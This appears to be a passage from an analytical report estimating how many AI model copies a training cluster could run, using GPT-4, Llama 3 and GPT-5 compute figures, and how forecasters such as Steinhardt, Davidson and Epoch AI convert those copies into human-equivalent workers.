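Steinhardt then projected the figure to 2030, when he expected a training run of about 10^28 FLOP, some 33,000 times GPT-3's. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing a training budget between parameters and data, both grow with the square root of the budget. Training data, and with it the number of copy-years, would therefore rise about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also about four times larger than the rule recommends for its budget, which brings the projection to 2.5 million copy-years. He reduced this to 1.8 million, mainly because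 developers may run short of text, and gave a range from 400,000 to 10 million. Assuming training takes less than 1.2 years, he concluded that the developer could run at least 1.5 million copies at once at human speed.

The same reasoning applied to Karnofsky's larger training budget gives far fewer copies than Karnofsky found. Steinhardt put it closer to 18 million copy-years.

Steinhardt mixes the two units in his summary. He expected each copy to work at five times human speed, so he wrote that the 1.8 million years of work could be done in 2.4 months. Doing so would take 1.8 million copies running at once at that speed, and their output would be six times that of the cluster in his calculation. This is possible only if the training run lasted no more than 2.4 months or the developer found more chips.

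### Estimates of copies running at once

The figure of 300,000 copies of GPT-4, which later estimates quote, comes from Tom Davidson, then a senior research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. He gave it to Gus Docker in a 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*, and said that each copy would produce ten words a second.

The calculation behind it appears in a footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. Davidson assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over four months, or about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. He used the Chinchilla rule to estimate that GPT-4 needs 10^12 FLOP per token. The cluster could then process 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second. The speed in the interview is ten words a second, which would give about 225,000 copies by the same calculation.

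Davidson's inputs differ from those above. His figure for compute per token implies about 500 billion active parameters, compared with Todd's 280 billion, and his total for training compute is 50% larger than Epoch AI's. His answer is still close to 365,000, because his figures imply about 10 trillion training tokens, not far from the usual estimate of 13 trillion, and an error in the number of parameters cancels out. He left out the utilisation correction, which would reduce his answer to about 90,000.

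Davidson also projected the number of copies for later models, assuming that each new generation of GPT would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the last. The cluster that trained GPT-5 could then run about 3 million copies of GPT-5, and the cluster that trained GPT-6 could run about 30 million copies of GPT-6. Each generation would take a hundred times as many FLOP to train, but only the tenfold increase in data would raise the number of copies.

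In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous author devrandom (2024) made a similar estimate for an open-weight model without using the training FLOP. devrandom multiplied the number of chips by the output of each, then divided by the speed of one copy. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 24,000 chips, and devrandom assumed that one H100 could produce 2,000 tokens a second from a model of that size. The published result was 1.6 million copies. A commenter pointed out that the calculation used 30 tokens a second per copy while the text said 40, and at 40 the result is 1.2 million.

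That is over ten times the corrected figure for GPT-4, even though each copy is three times as fast. Much of the difference arises because the model is small compared with the cluster. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, only slightly more than GPT-4, so the two training runs correspond to a similar number of copy-years. But 24,000 H100s working at 40% of their rated speed could have trained it in about eight days. Meta was also training a model with 400 billion parameters at the time. If output falls in proportion to model size, the cluster could run only about 210,000 copies of that larger model.

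The assumed output per chip may also be too high for long conversations. The commenter on Todd's article who estimated input speeds had run Llama 3 70B on eight H100s with long prompts. The server processed about 100,000 input tokens a second but generated only about 3,200, or 400 per chip, though the commenter thought the setup was probably far from optimal. At 400 tokens a second per chip, devrandom's cluster could run 240,000 copies, each generating 40 tokens a second.

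In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defined "powerful AI" partly by how many copies could run. He wrote that the resources used to train it could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. He gave no calculation for the figure. Amodei repeats the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported the passage as a prediction that clusters would reach this size by about 2027.

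The formula gives the size of the training run that Amodei's figure would require. If human speed is 500 tokens a minute and training takes 100 days, the run would have to process about 240 trillion tokens to leave enough chips for one million copies at ten times human speed. That is around 18 times the estimate for GPT-4. At a hundred times human speed, the run would have to process 2.4 quadrillion tokens. A utilisation correction like the one for GPT-4 would raise both figures.

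The table converts each estimate to the number of copies that could work at 500 tokens a minute, Steinhardt's figure for human thinking speed. This rate is used only to compare speed, and a copy that writes as fast as a person thinks may do much better or much worse work than that person.

| Estimate | Published figure | Copies at once | Copy-years from the training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, system of about 2036 | several hundred million copies for a year | 300 million after a one-year training run, 1.2 billion after 100 days | 300 million |
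| Steinhardt, model of 2030 | 1.8 million years of work | at least 1.5 million | 1.8 million |
| Planned Obsolescence, GPT-4 | 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second | 360,000 | 120,000 |
| devrandom, Llama 3 70B | 1.6 million copies at 30 tokens a second | 5.8 million | 170,000 |
| Amodei, powerful AI | millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | at least 10 to 100 million | not given |
| The formula above, GPT-4 | 365,000 copies at 13 tokens a second | 570,000 | 150,000 |

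devrandom's count of copies at once starts from the output of a chip in inference, so it already allows for low utilisation. The other calculations don't, and a correction as large as GPT-4's would cut them by about 70%. Even so, the estimates for models that existed at the time lie within a factor of two of each other in copy-years. The much larger numbers all belong to future systems, and they depend on how much more data developers will use to train them.

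### Whether the chips are free to run copies

The step from training hardware to running copies rests on four premises:

1. The developer still has the chips when training ends.
2. It does not need them for its next training run.
3. Chips that are good for training are also good for inference.
4. The model the developer runs is the one it trained.

Davidson told Docker that once OpenAI had trained GPT-4, it "still had these chips sitting around". A developer that rents its chips is less certain to have them after training, because the owner can rent them to someone else when the lease ends, and the developer may have spent its whole budget on training. The chips still exist, though, so keeping them depends on whether the developer can pay. A company that raised the money for a training run with an uncertain result should find it easier to raise the same amount again once it has a model that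 does valuable work. If the model turns out to be worth little, the chips may well go to other users, but then the number of copies hardly matters.

The next training run is a more serious competitor for chips. Developers train one model after another, and they also need chips for the experiments that lead up to each run. If half the cluster goes back to training, it can run only 55,000 copies of GPT-4 instead of 110,000. The developer could delay the next model whenever running copies of the present one is worth more, so the full figure still measures what it could do, but it isn't a good forecast of what it will do. The conflict is sharpest if the copies are doing AI research, because they need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. However, a developer with customers usually has more chips than it used for a single training run, and the formula leaves out the additional chips.

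How well training chips suit inference depends on how fast each copy has to run. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that GPUs do exceptionally well when serving many users at low to medium speeds, but are less suited to very fast responses. The minimum is therefore most reliable for large numbers of copies at moderate speeds. Steinhardt gives a theoretical rule that making each copy k² times faster cuts the number of copies by a factor of k³, which reduces total output by a factor of k. Under this rule, a cluster that can run 300,000 copies at five times human speed can run only 2,400 at 125 times human speed, since each copy is 25 times faster (k = 5).

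The loss of utilisation in moving from training to inference has also been shrinking. Todd estimates that the inference output of NVIDIA's chips rose about 20-fold over five years while their rated arithmetic speed rose 8-fold, partly because newer chips have much more memory bandwidth. He thought inference might eventually reach about half of the rated speed. Since he puts training at 33%, the utilisation correction would then increase the number of copies. Running the model with less precise numbers than in training can raise output further, since a chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The correction for GPT-4, which cuts the count by 70%, may therefore not hold for newer systems.

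The last premise fails if the developer trains one model and mainly runs another. For example, it might use a large model to train a smaller one that imitates it, which is called distillation. The same chips could then run more copies, but these would be copies of the smaller model, which might be less capable. The formula still gives the number of copies of the large model that the developer could run.

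There could also be fewer workers than copies. devrandom raises the possibility that a group of weaker models working together will reach human level before any single model does. Each human-level worker would then require several copies, so there would be fewer of the first such workers than the formula suggests. In Planned Obsolescence, Davidson avoids this problem by counting an AI as expert-level only if each forward pass is as useful as a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. The calculation also changes for models that learn partly by reinforcement learning, or that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, because 6ND describes training on existing text.

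Even if all four premises hold, they only show how many copies the hardware could run, not how many are running. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, but Davidson thought it had probably finished training in 2022, so the hardware could have run many copies for some time before the public had access. After release, the number of copies running at a given moment depends on how much people use them. Steinhardt roughly estimated this use for ChatGPT, which had about 13 million daily users in January 2023 and then ran on a model older than GPT-4. If each user requested a few minutes' worth of text, ChatGPT produced as much each day as about 50,000 people thinking around the clock. With the utilisation correction but no allowance for input, GPT-4's training cluster could have run about 170,000 copies at human thinking speed.

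## How the way a model is trained changes the number of copies

The minimum number of copies, 3D/(sT) before the correction for utilisation, depends on how many tokens the developer trains on (D) and how long the training run lasts (T). Developers usually choose these to get the best model for their budget, or the cheapest one to run, and seldom consider the number of copies.

### Model size, data and time

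Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters and data grow in equal proportion, so a developer with 100 times the compute used to train GPT-4 would train a model with ten times the active parameters on ten times the tokens. To finish in the same time, it would need 100 times as many chips of the same kind. Those chips could run ten times as many copies of the new model as GPT-4's training chips could run of GPT-4.

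The table applies this and three other changes to the estimates for GPT-4, again before the correction for utilisation.

| Change | Active parameters | Training tokens | Days | A100 chips | Copies at 13 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 95 | 24,000 | 365,000 |
| 100 times the compute, Chinchilla rule | 2.8 trillion | 130 trillion | 95 | 2.4 million | 3.65 million |
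| Half the parameters, twice the tokens | 140 billion | 26 trillion | 95 | 24,000 | 730,000 |
| Same training on half the chips | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 190 | 12,000 | 183,000 |
| Same chips for twice as long, Chinchilla rule | 400 billion | 18 trillion | 190 | 24,000 | 260,000 |

In the last row, the developer uses twice as much compute as OpenAI did but can run fewer copies, because part of the extra compute goes into a model 1.4 times as large, which has to run on the same chips. If the developer kept the model at 280 billion parameters and used all the extra time to train on more text, the number of copies would stay at 365,000.

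The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. A developer that expects heavy use can do better by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than the rule prescribes. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 per parameter, compared with around 20 under the rule. Following the rule with the same compute would have produced a model of about 230 billion parameters trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been somewhat better, but Meta's training chips could have run less than a third as many copies of it.

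The hundredfold increase in the table is also larger than many developers have needed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That is at most five times the estimate for GPT-4. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of that size lasting 95 days would support at most 820,000 copies, compared with the 3 million that Davidson projected for the generation after GPT-4 by assuming a hundredfold increase in compute. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for making models much better without much more training compute, and that kind of progress doesn't make the training cluster larger.

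### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same performance with different mixtures of training and inference compute. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Epoch AI, 2023) estimates how far each can replace the other. It measures the tradeoff in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and excludes any range where saving one order of magnitude of one kind of compute would require six or more of the other. The table gives four of the results as ordinary multiples.

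| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute per task | Tasks the same chips can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 16 times as much | a fifth | 5 times as many |
| Pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero and retrains the rest | about 10 times as much | about a tenth | about 10 times as many |
| Taking many answers and choosing one, where checking is costly | a tenth | 28 times as much | one in 28 |
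| Taking many answers and choosing one, where checking is cheap | a thousandth | a million times as much | one in a million |

Overtraining and pruning reduce the compute needed for each token, so the same chips can run more copies. Generating many answers to a single task occupies many copies. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to have answers that are easy to check, but one of their examples of such a task, writing programs that pass automatic tests, is now a large part of what agents do.

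Overtraining with a fifth of the parameters and 16 times the training compute means training on about 79 times as many tokens. If the developer uses the same chips as before, training takes 16 times as long, and the chips can then run five times as many copies. If it buys enough chips to finish training in the original time, it has 16 times as many chips and can run 79 times as many copies. Applied to GPT-4, this tradeoff would require about a quadrillion tokens, nearly 70 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. A developer would probably run out of good text long before reaching the limit in the table.

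Later models provide a test of the exchange in the other direction. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To reach the same score, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is 14 times as many, within the 10 to 100 times that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most tasks. (MIRI gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) But each token from a smaller model takes less compute. If both models followed the Chinchilla rule, the smaller one would have about a third of the parameters, so the same chips would answer between a fourth and a fifth as many questions with the smaller model, rather than a fourteenth as many.

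Ege Erdil's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (Epoch AI, 2024) uses these exchange rates to work out how a developer should divide its compute. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) for training and 100 for inference, and can make up for a tenfold cut in either with a tenfold increase in the other. If it used 10 zettaFLOP for each instead, users would notice no difference, and the total would fall from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

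The general rule follows from a formula that Epoch AI uses in its work on increasing returns. Output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c measures how well training compute replaces inference compute. Multiplying T by 10 raises output as much as multiplying I by 10^c. For a fixed total of compute, output is highest when T = cI, so a developer should split compute equally if c is 1 and put two thirds into training if c is 2. One share should be ten times the other only if c is 10 or 0.1, and Erdil found no values that extreme in the evidence.

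In Erdil's example, the developer's training hardware could at first have done only 1% of its inference in the time that training took, but after the change it could do all of it. When a developer spends equally on training and inference, the number of copies its training chips can run is both a minimum and a rough estimate of how many it will run, if the model stays in service for about as long as it took to train. If the model is in service for three times as long, the average is a third of that number.

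Erdil used a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At 13 tokens a second per copy, that is the output of 89,000 copies running around the clock. GPT-4's training chips could have run about 110,000 copies, ignoring the computation needed to process input. The two figures are close partly by luck, because OpenAI was serving several models of different sizes.

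The estimate is less useful once research is included. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. This spending also improves the released models, so it arguably counts as training in Erdil's comparison. A developer that spent as much on inference as on all its R&D compute would spend roughly four to ten times as much on inference as on its final runs, and the number of copies running would exceed the minimum by a similar factor.

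### When a task takes a hundred times as many tokens

Reasoning models, the first of which was OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that this reduces how much work copies of a new model can do when it is first ready. If developers improve a model by using 100 times as much inference compute on each task, a given set of chips can handle only 1% as many tasks as it could with an equally capable model improved through pretraining instead, the initial training on text.

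GPT-4's training cluster could run 110,000 copies, each writing 13 tokens a second. Together they could complete about 1,400 tasks a second if each task took 1,000 tokens, or about 14 if each took 100,000. Ord describes this as a hundredfold fall in the number of copies. By this report's definition, the number of copies stays about the same, apart from the effect of the extra memory and attention computation that longer texts need, but each copy takes over two hours per task instead of 77 seconds. Ord notes that the systems can equally be described as slower, and that the loss in human-days of work is the same either way.

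A 100-fold increase in inference compute is large but realistic. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with 3.7, a reasoning model probably built from it, and finds that the newer model could make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. Most of its improvement came from the extra length. On AIME, a mathematics competition, several reasoning models' scores rise from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times as much inference compute.

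A pretrained model as capable as the reasoning model would be larger, which narrows the gap in how many tasks the two can complete. Ord first made this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which gives a rule of thumb that one order of magnitude more inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude more pretraining. Multiplying inference by 100 is then worth 25 times as much pretraining, which under the Chinchilla rule means five times as many parameters. The developer could run only a fifth as many copies of the larger model on the same chips, so the reasoning model would complete a twentieth as many tasks as the larger model, rather than a hundredth.

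However, a developer that trained the larger model in the same time would have 25 times as many chips. If each developer uses its own training hardware, the one with the larger model can do 500 times as many tasks on the day training ends. Ord's factor of 100 lies between these results because he holds both the number of chips and the compute per token constant.

Not every task needs the extra tokens, and a developer can vary the number from one task to the next. If one task in a hundred takes 100 times as many tokens as usual and the rest take the usual number, the average only about doubles, and the chips still complete about half as many tasks as before. The loss is greatest for work in which every task is hard. For such work, Ord expects that the first human-level systems might even cost more to run than people cost to employ. Researchers could then study these systems before companies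 had a reason to use them widely.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that although new abilities often need long outputs at first, the burden doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. If prices were proportional to the computing each token required, the same chips could do about three times as much of this work after eight months, rather than the nearly nine times suggested by the drop in tokens alone.

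Some of the saving comes from training models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Developers can also distil a large model's reasoning into a smaller one. Epoch AI estimates that, overall, the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in cost would be offset in two to three years. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the cost of real work may fall more slowly.

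Ord described a more ambitious form of distillation in the Forethought article. A developer could train a new model to immediately give the answers that the old model reached only after long reasoning, then let the new model reason at length and repeat the process. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, using a search through possible moves instead of long reasoning. The final program had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above any human, and 3,055 without it, about the level of a professional. Distillation had therefore put much of the ability into the model itself, though far from all of it. Ord thought it unclear whether the method would work as well for language models.

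The two positions mostly concern different times. Ord's argument is about the day a model launches, and a fall in cost over the next two years doesn't increase the number of workers the chips can run that day. But his argument applies only to tasks that the new model can do and older ones couldn't. On tasks that older models could do, a new model often needs fewer tokens from the start. Ord found that OpenAI's o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, and that GPT-5 matched o3 with a similar reduction. So a new model may launch with a large workforce for tasks that older models could already do, but a small one for the hardest tasks.

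### Reinforcement learning as mass inference

Models learn to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes GRPO, a widely used method in which the model produces several answers to each question. Each attempt is called a rollout and counts as one running copy of the model while it is in progress.

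*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the computing for RL into generating rollouts, updating the weights, and grading. Training on a token takes three times as many FLOP as generating it, so if the developer trains on every token once, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP for the two steps. But at the utilisation estimated for GPT-4, generation takes slightly more than half the chips' time. Grading often means running another language model, which adds inference.

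Two companies have given figures that show how large these populations are. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said in a 2025 statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that training its model Composer required hundreds of thousands of coding environments running at the same time. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November 2026 talk by the researcher Nathan Lambert, includes Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 2 minutes for following instructions, 34 minutes for competitive programming, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering.

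Assuming a million was the day's total and the medians are close to the averages, about 1,400 rollouts would have been open at once if all were of the shortest kind, and about 65,000 if all were software engineering. The actual number depends on the mix, and would be near the top of that range only if most of the tasks were long. As with Cursor's environments, some of the open rollouts would be waiting for tools.

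The share of compute that goes to RL has risen quickly. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as small compared with pretraining. A month later, an xAI chart suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Lambert shows a later SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Pretraining falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while RL and other post-training (training done after pretraining) rises from 5% to 55%. By then, post-training accounts for nearly 90% of the two combined. The figures for the later quarters are projections, and they may include experiments as well as final runs.

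Cursor reports similar figures for single models. According to its *Introducing Composer 1.5*, post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. *Composer* reports that additional training and RL took 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which starts from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

Research on how best to divide a training budget gives less support for such high RL shares. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for a model of fixed size, the best share for RL starts low and grows with the budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that pretraining should get the largest share, and that the best share for RL rises with the budget at first and then falls. But both studies count the full cost of pretraining in each model's budget. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports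 that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. A developer that reuses a base model pays for pretraining once and for RL several times.

OpenAI's choice of base model for GPT-5 also affected how many copies could be run. OpenAI had a larger model, GPT-4.5, but expanded post-training on a smaller one because post-training is harder on large models and it was short of time because of competitors, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, and each copy cost less to run.

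More generally, RL adds training compute without adding parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer that uses ten times the training compute can run only about three times as many copies, because the model grows too. If it spends all the additional compute on RL and finishes in the same time, it needs ten times as many chips but the model stays the same size, so it can run ten times as many copies. The formula 3D/(sT) leaves this out because D counts only the text used in pretraining. For a model like Composer 2.5, with 85% of its compute in later training, total training compute is nearly seven times the pretraining compute. If one developer did all the training in the time the formula allows for pretraining, its chips could run nearly seven times as many copies as the formula gives. Cursor's hardware would support fewer copies than that, because Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, had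 already done the pretraining on its own chips.

RL's low utilisation further raises the number of chips a developer needs to do the same number of FLOP in the same time. Denain and Wu assume that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's rated speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining, and their appendix uses a lower range of 1% to 10%. Since much of RL is already inference, those chips should also lose less speed when they move on to ordinary work than GPT-4's chips did.

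RL also changes how Erdil's rule divides compute between training and inference. Ord estimates that using ten times as much RL improves performance as much as using three times as much inference. When RL was 1% of training compute, multiplying it by ten added only 9% to the cost of training, so developers had good reason to do it. With RL at nearly 90%, the same step makes training about nine times as expensive. Using Ord's estimate, Erdil's rule would put about 36% of compute into training and 64% into inference. In the SemiAnalysis estimate for the end of 2026, the two kinds of training take 62%, leaving at most 38% for inference. That ratio of training to inference is about three times what the rule gives, though still well short of a tenfold imbalance. Epoch AI doubts Ord's estimate, which is based on a few published charts, and points to newer RL methods that improve performance more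 than twice as much for the same increase in compute. If RL is more effective than Ord estimates, the rule would justify more training.

Running copies for training doesn't always compete with running them for customers. Cursor also trains Composer on its users' real sessions, so the same copies do paid work and produce the data for the next round of training. It releases improved versions several times a day.

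## How copies are converted into human workers

A copy may work faster than a person, work longer hours, or do worse work, so ten thousand copies rarely do the work of ten thousand people. Forecasters therefore convert copies into human-equivalent workers. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI running time that does as much of a given kind of work as one full-time person. The definition specifies the kind of work because running time that does the work of several translators may not do the work of one plumber.

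Forecasters usually estimate how much a fleet of chips produces in a day and divide that by how much one person produces in a day. They have made this comparison in four ways.

### Four conversions

One method is to estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match a human brain, then divide the chip fleet's total FLOP/s by that number. Hanson's 1994 example used this method, and Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s per copy comes from the same line of work.

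Steinhardt put human thinking at 500 tokens a minute, or about 240,000 in an eight-hour day. A model that writes that many tokens counts as having done a day's work, if each of its tokens is worth as much as a token of human thought.

Copies can be converted into human workers by measuring the tasks they finish. The evaluation group METR tests models on software tasks that take people a known amount of time, such as finding the fault in a program. If a model finishes a task that takes a person an hour, the tokens it uses count as an hour of human work, and eight times as many count as an eight-hour working day.

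The simplest conversion is based on hours worked. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes 40, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees. This method requires no knowledge of the model, but it assumes that an hour of the agent's work is equivalent to an hour of a person's.

The table applies all four to one copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 that writes 35 tokens a second without a break. It uses estimates, explained below, of how much computing and how many tokens GPT-5 needs.

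| Conversion | What one full-time person counts as | What the copy counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Brain computation | 10^15 FLOP/s around the clock | 0.004 to 0.02 workers |
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens a day | 12.6 workers |
| Tokens per task | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 0.4 to 3.8 workers |
| Hours | 40 hours a week | 4.2 workers |

### An estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI applied the first three conversions to OpenAI's chips to find out how many workers the company could deploy on tasks that its models could already do.

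One of Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's daily token output starts from the hardware. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that the company had 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). About 44% of these, or 480,000, were running models rather than being used for training or experiments. At 5% to 30% of their rated speed, they could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion FLOP. The chips could therefore generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

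The other way starts from usage. ChatGPT's users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. At that rate of growth, the number would have reached about 4 billion by September. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for software that calls the models directly, which gives 20 trillion tokens a day.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion. Epoch AI compared this with Google's figure of about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025. The comparison is loose because Google's figure is for all tokens processed, which may include text that its models only read.

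At 240,000 tokens per person per day, 19 trillion tokens a day are equivalent to about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a METR task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens a day are equivalent to only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined these two conversions because the value of a GPT-5 token varies widely between tasks. In translation, for example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

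Epoch AI also tried converting compute into human brains, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. Spread over a day, 10^25 FLOP is 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough for only about 100,000 brains.

The median of 7 million is over three times the staff of the world's largest employer and several hundred times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI labs, but two orders of magnitude smaller than the world's workforce. Epoch AI stressed that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million employees, because its models could do only some of the tasks in those jobs.

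### Why one fleet gives such different answers

Before rounding, the thinking-speed conversion gives nearly 700 times as many workers as the brain conversion. (Epoch AI puts the gap between the brain result and its own estimate at about 500-fold, but the median of 7 million is only about 70 times the brain result.)

Two differences account for the factor of 700. The brain conversion compares the chips with brains that run all day, while the thinking-speed conversion compares them with people who think for eight hours a day, which accounts for a factor of 3. The remaining factor of about 230 comes from the difference in computation per token. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s and thinks 500 tokens a minute uses 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP per token, whereas Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 5 × 10^11.

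Assuming equal hours, a GPT-5 token is worth 1/230 of a human token under the brain conversion and the same as a human token under the thinking-speed conversion. The METR tasks give a value between 1/33 and 1/3, at least for software.

The gap shrinks as models grow. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 would have 100 times the active parameters. Each token would take about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP, nearly half the figure for the brain, so the two conversions would differ only about twofold if both used the same hours.

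Estimates of the brain's computing power also vary by orders of magnitude. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. In one of his methods, he estimated how many signals pass between nerve cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between these cells, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

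*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) argues for a lower figure. Byrnes estimates at most 10^14 signals a second and thinks 1 FLOP is enough for each, because a synapse may contribute little more than a simple logical operation. He would then divide the result by perhaps 100, a number he doesn't justify. He expects a large reduction because programmers who understood how the brain learns could write the method directly, without simulating nerve cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them.

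Byrnes contrasts this with the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, in early 2023, which was that a human-level system would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. OpenAI's chips would amount to 1.2 million workers if each needed 10^14 FLOP/s, but fewer than 400 at the Metaculus figure.

Carlsmith and Byrnes estimated how much computing would be enough with the right software, which may not exist yet. Their figures can help forecast future systems whose design nobody knows. For a model that already exists, measuring how many tokens it needs for real tasks is a better guide.

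The thinking-speed conversion also depends on the human speed chosen, because the same output replaces more people if each person is assumed to be slower. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used 100 tokens a minute for a person's inner monologue. Davidson's ten words a second is a deliberately high figure for everything a person thinks, says and writes. Forecasters could also use the average typing speed, about 52 words a minute, or the average reading speed, about 238 words a minute.

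| Human speed | Tokens a minute | Tokens in eight hours | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 69 | 33,000 | 570 million |
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 100 | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Reading | 317 | 152,000 | 125 million |
| Thinking (Steinhardt, Epoch AI) | 500 | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Thinking, speaking and writing (Davidson) | 800 | 384,000 | 50 million |

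A forecaster can correct any of these figures with a factor k, which is the amount of work one model token does relative to one human token:

workers = k × (model tokens per day) ÷ (human tokens per day)

With thinking speed as the human rate, the METR tasks imply that k was between 0.03 and 0.3 for GPT-5 on software. It could be above 1 for translation, and 0.001 or less for work that the model does badly and at great length. The choice of human speed matters less once someone has measured k, because the two offset each other.

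### What an hour of an agent's time is worth

Epoch AI didn't convert OpenAI's fleet by hours, but the conversion can be done from its figures. An output of 19 trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, or about 6.3 million copies each writing 35 tokens a second. Counting each copy as 4.2 workers gives 26 million workers. If each copy wrote twice as fast and total output stayed the same, the same work would count as that of only 13 million workers, because there would be half as many copies.

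OpenAI has used hours to measure how much its own researchers rely on agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time.

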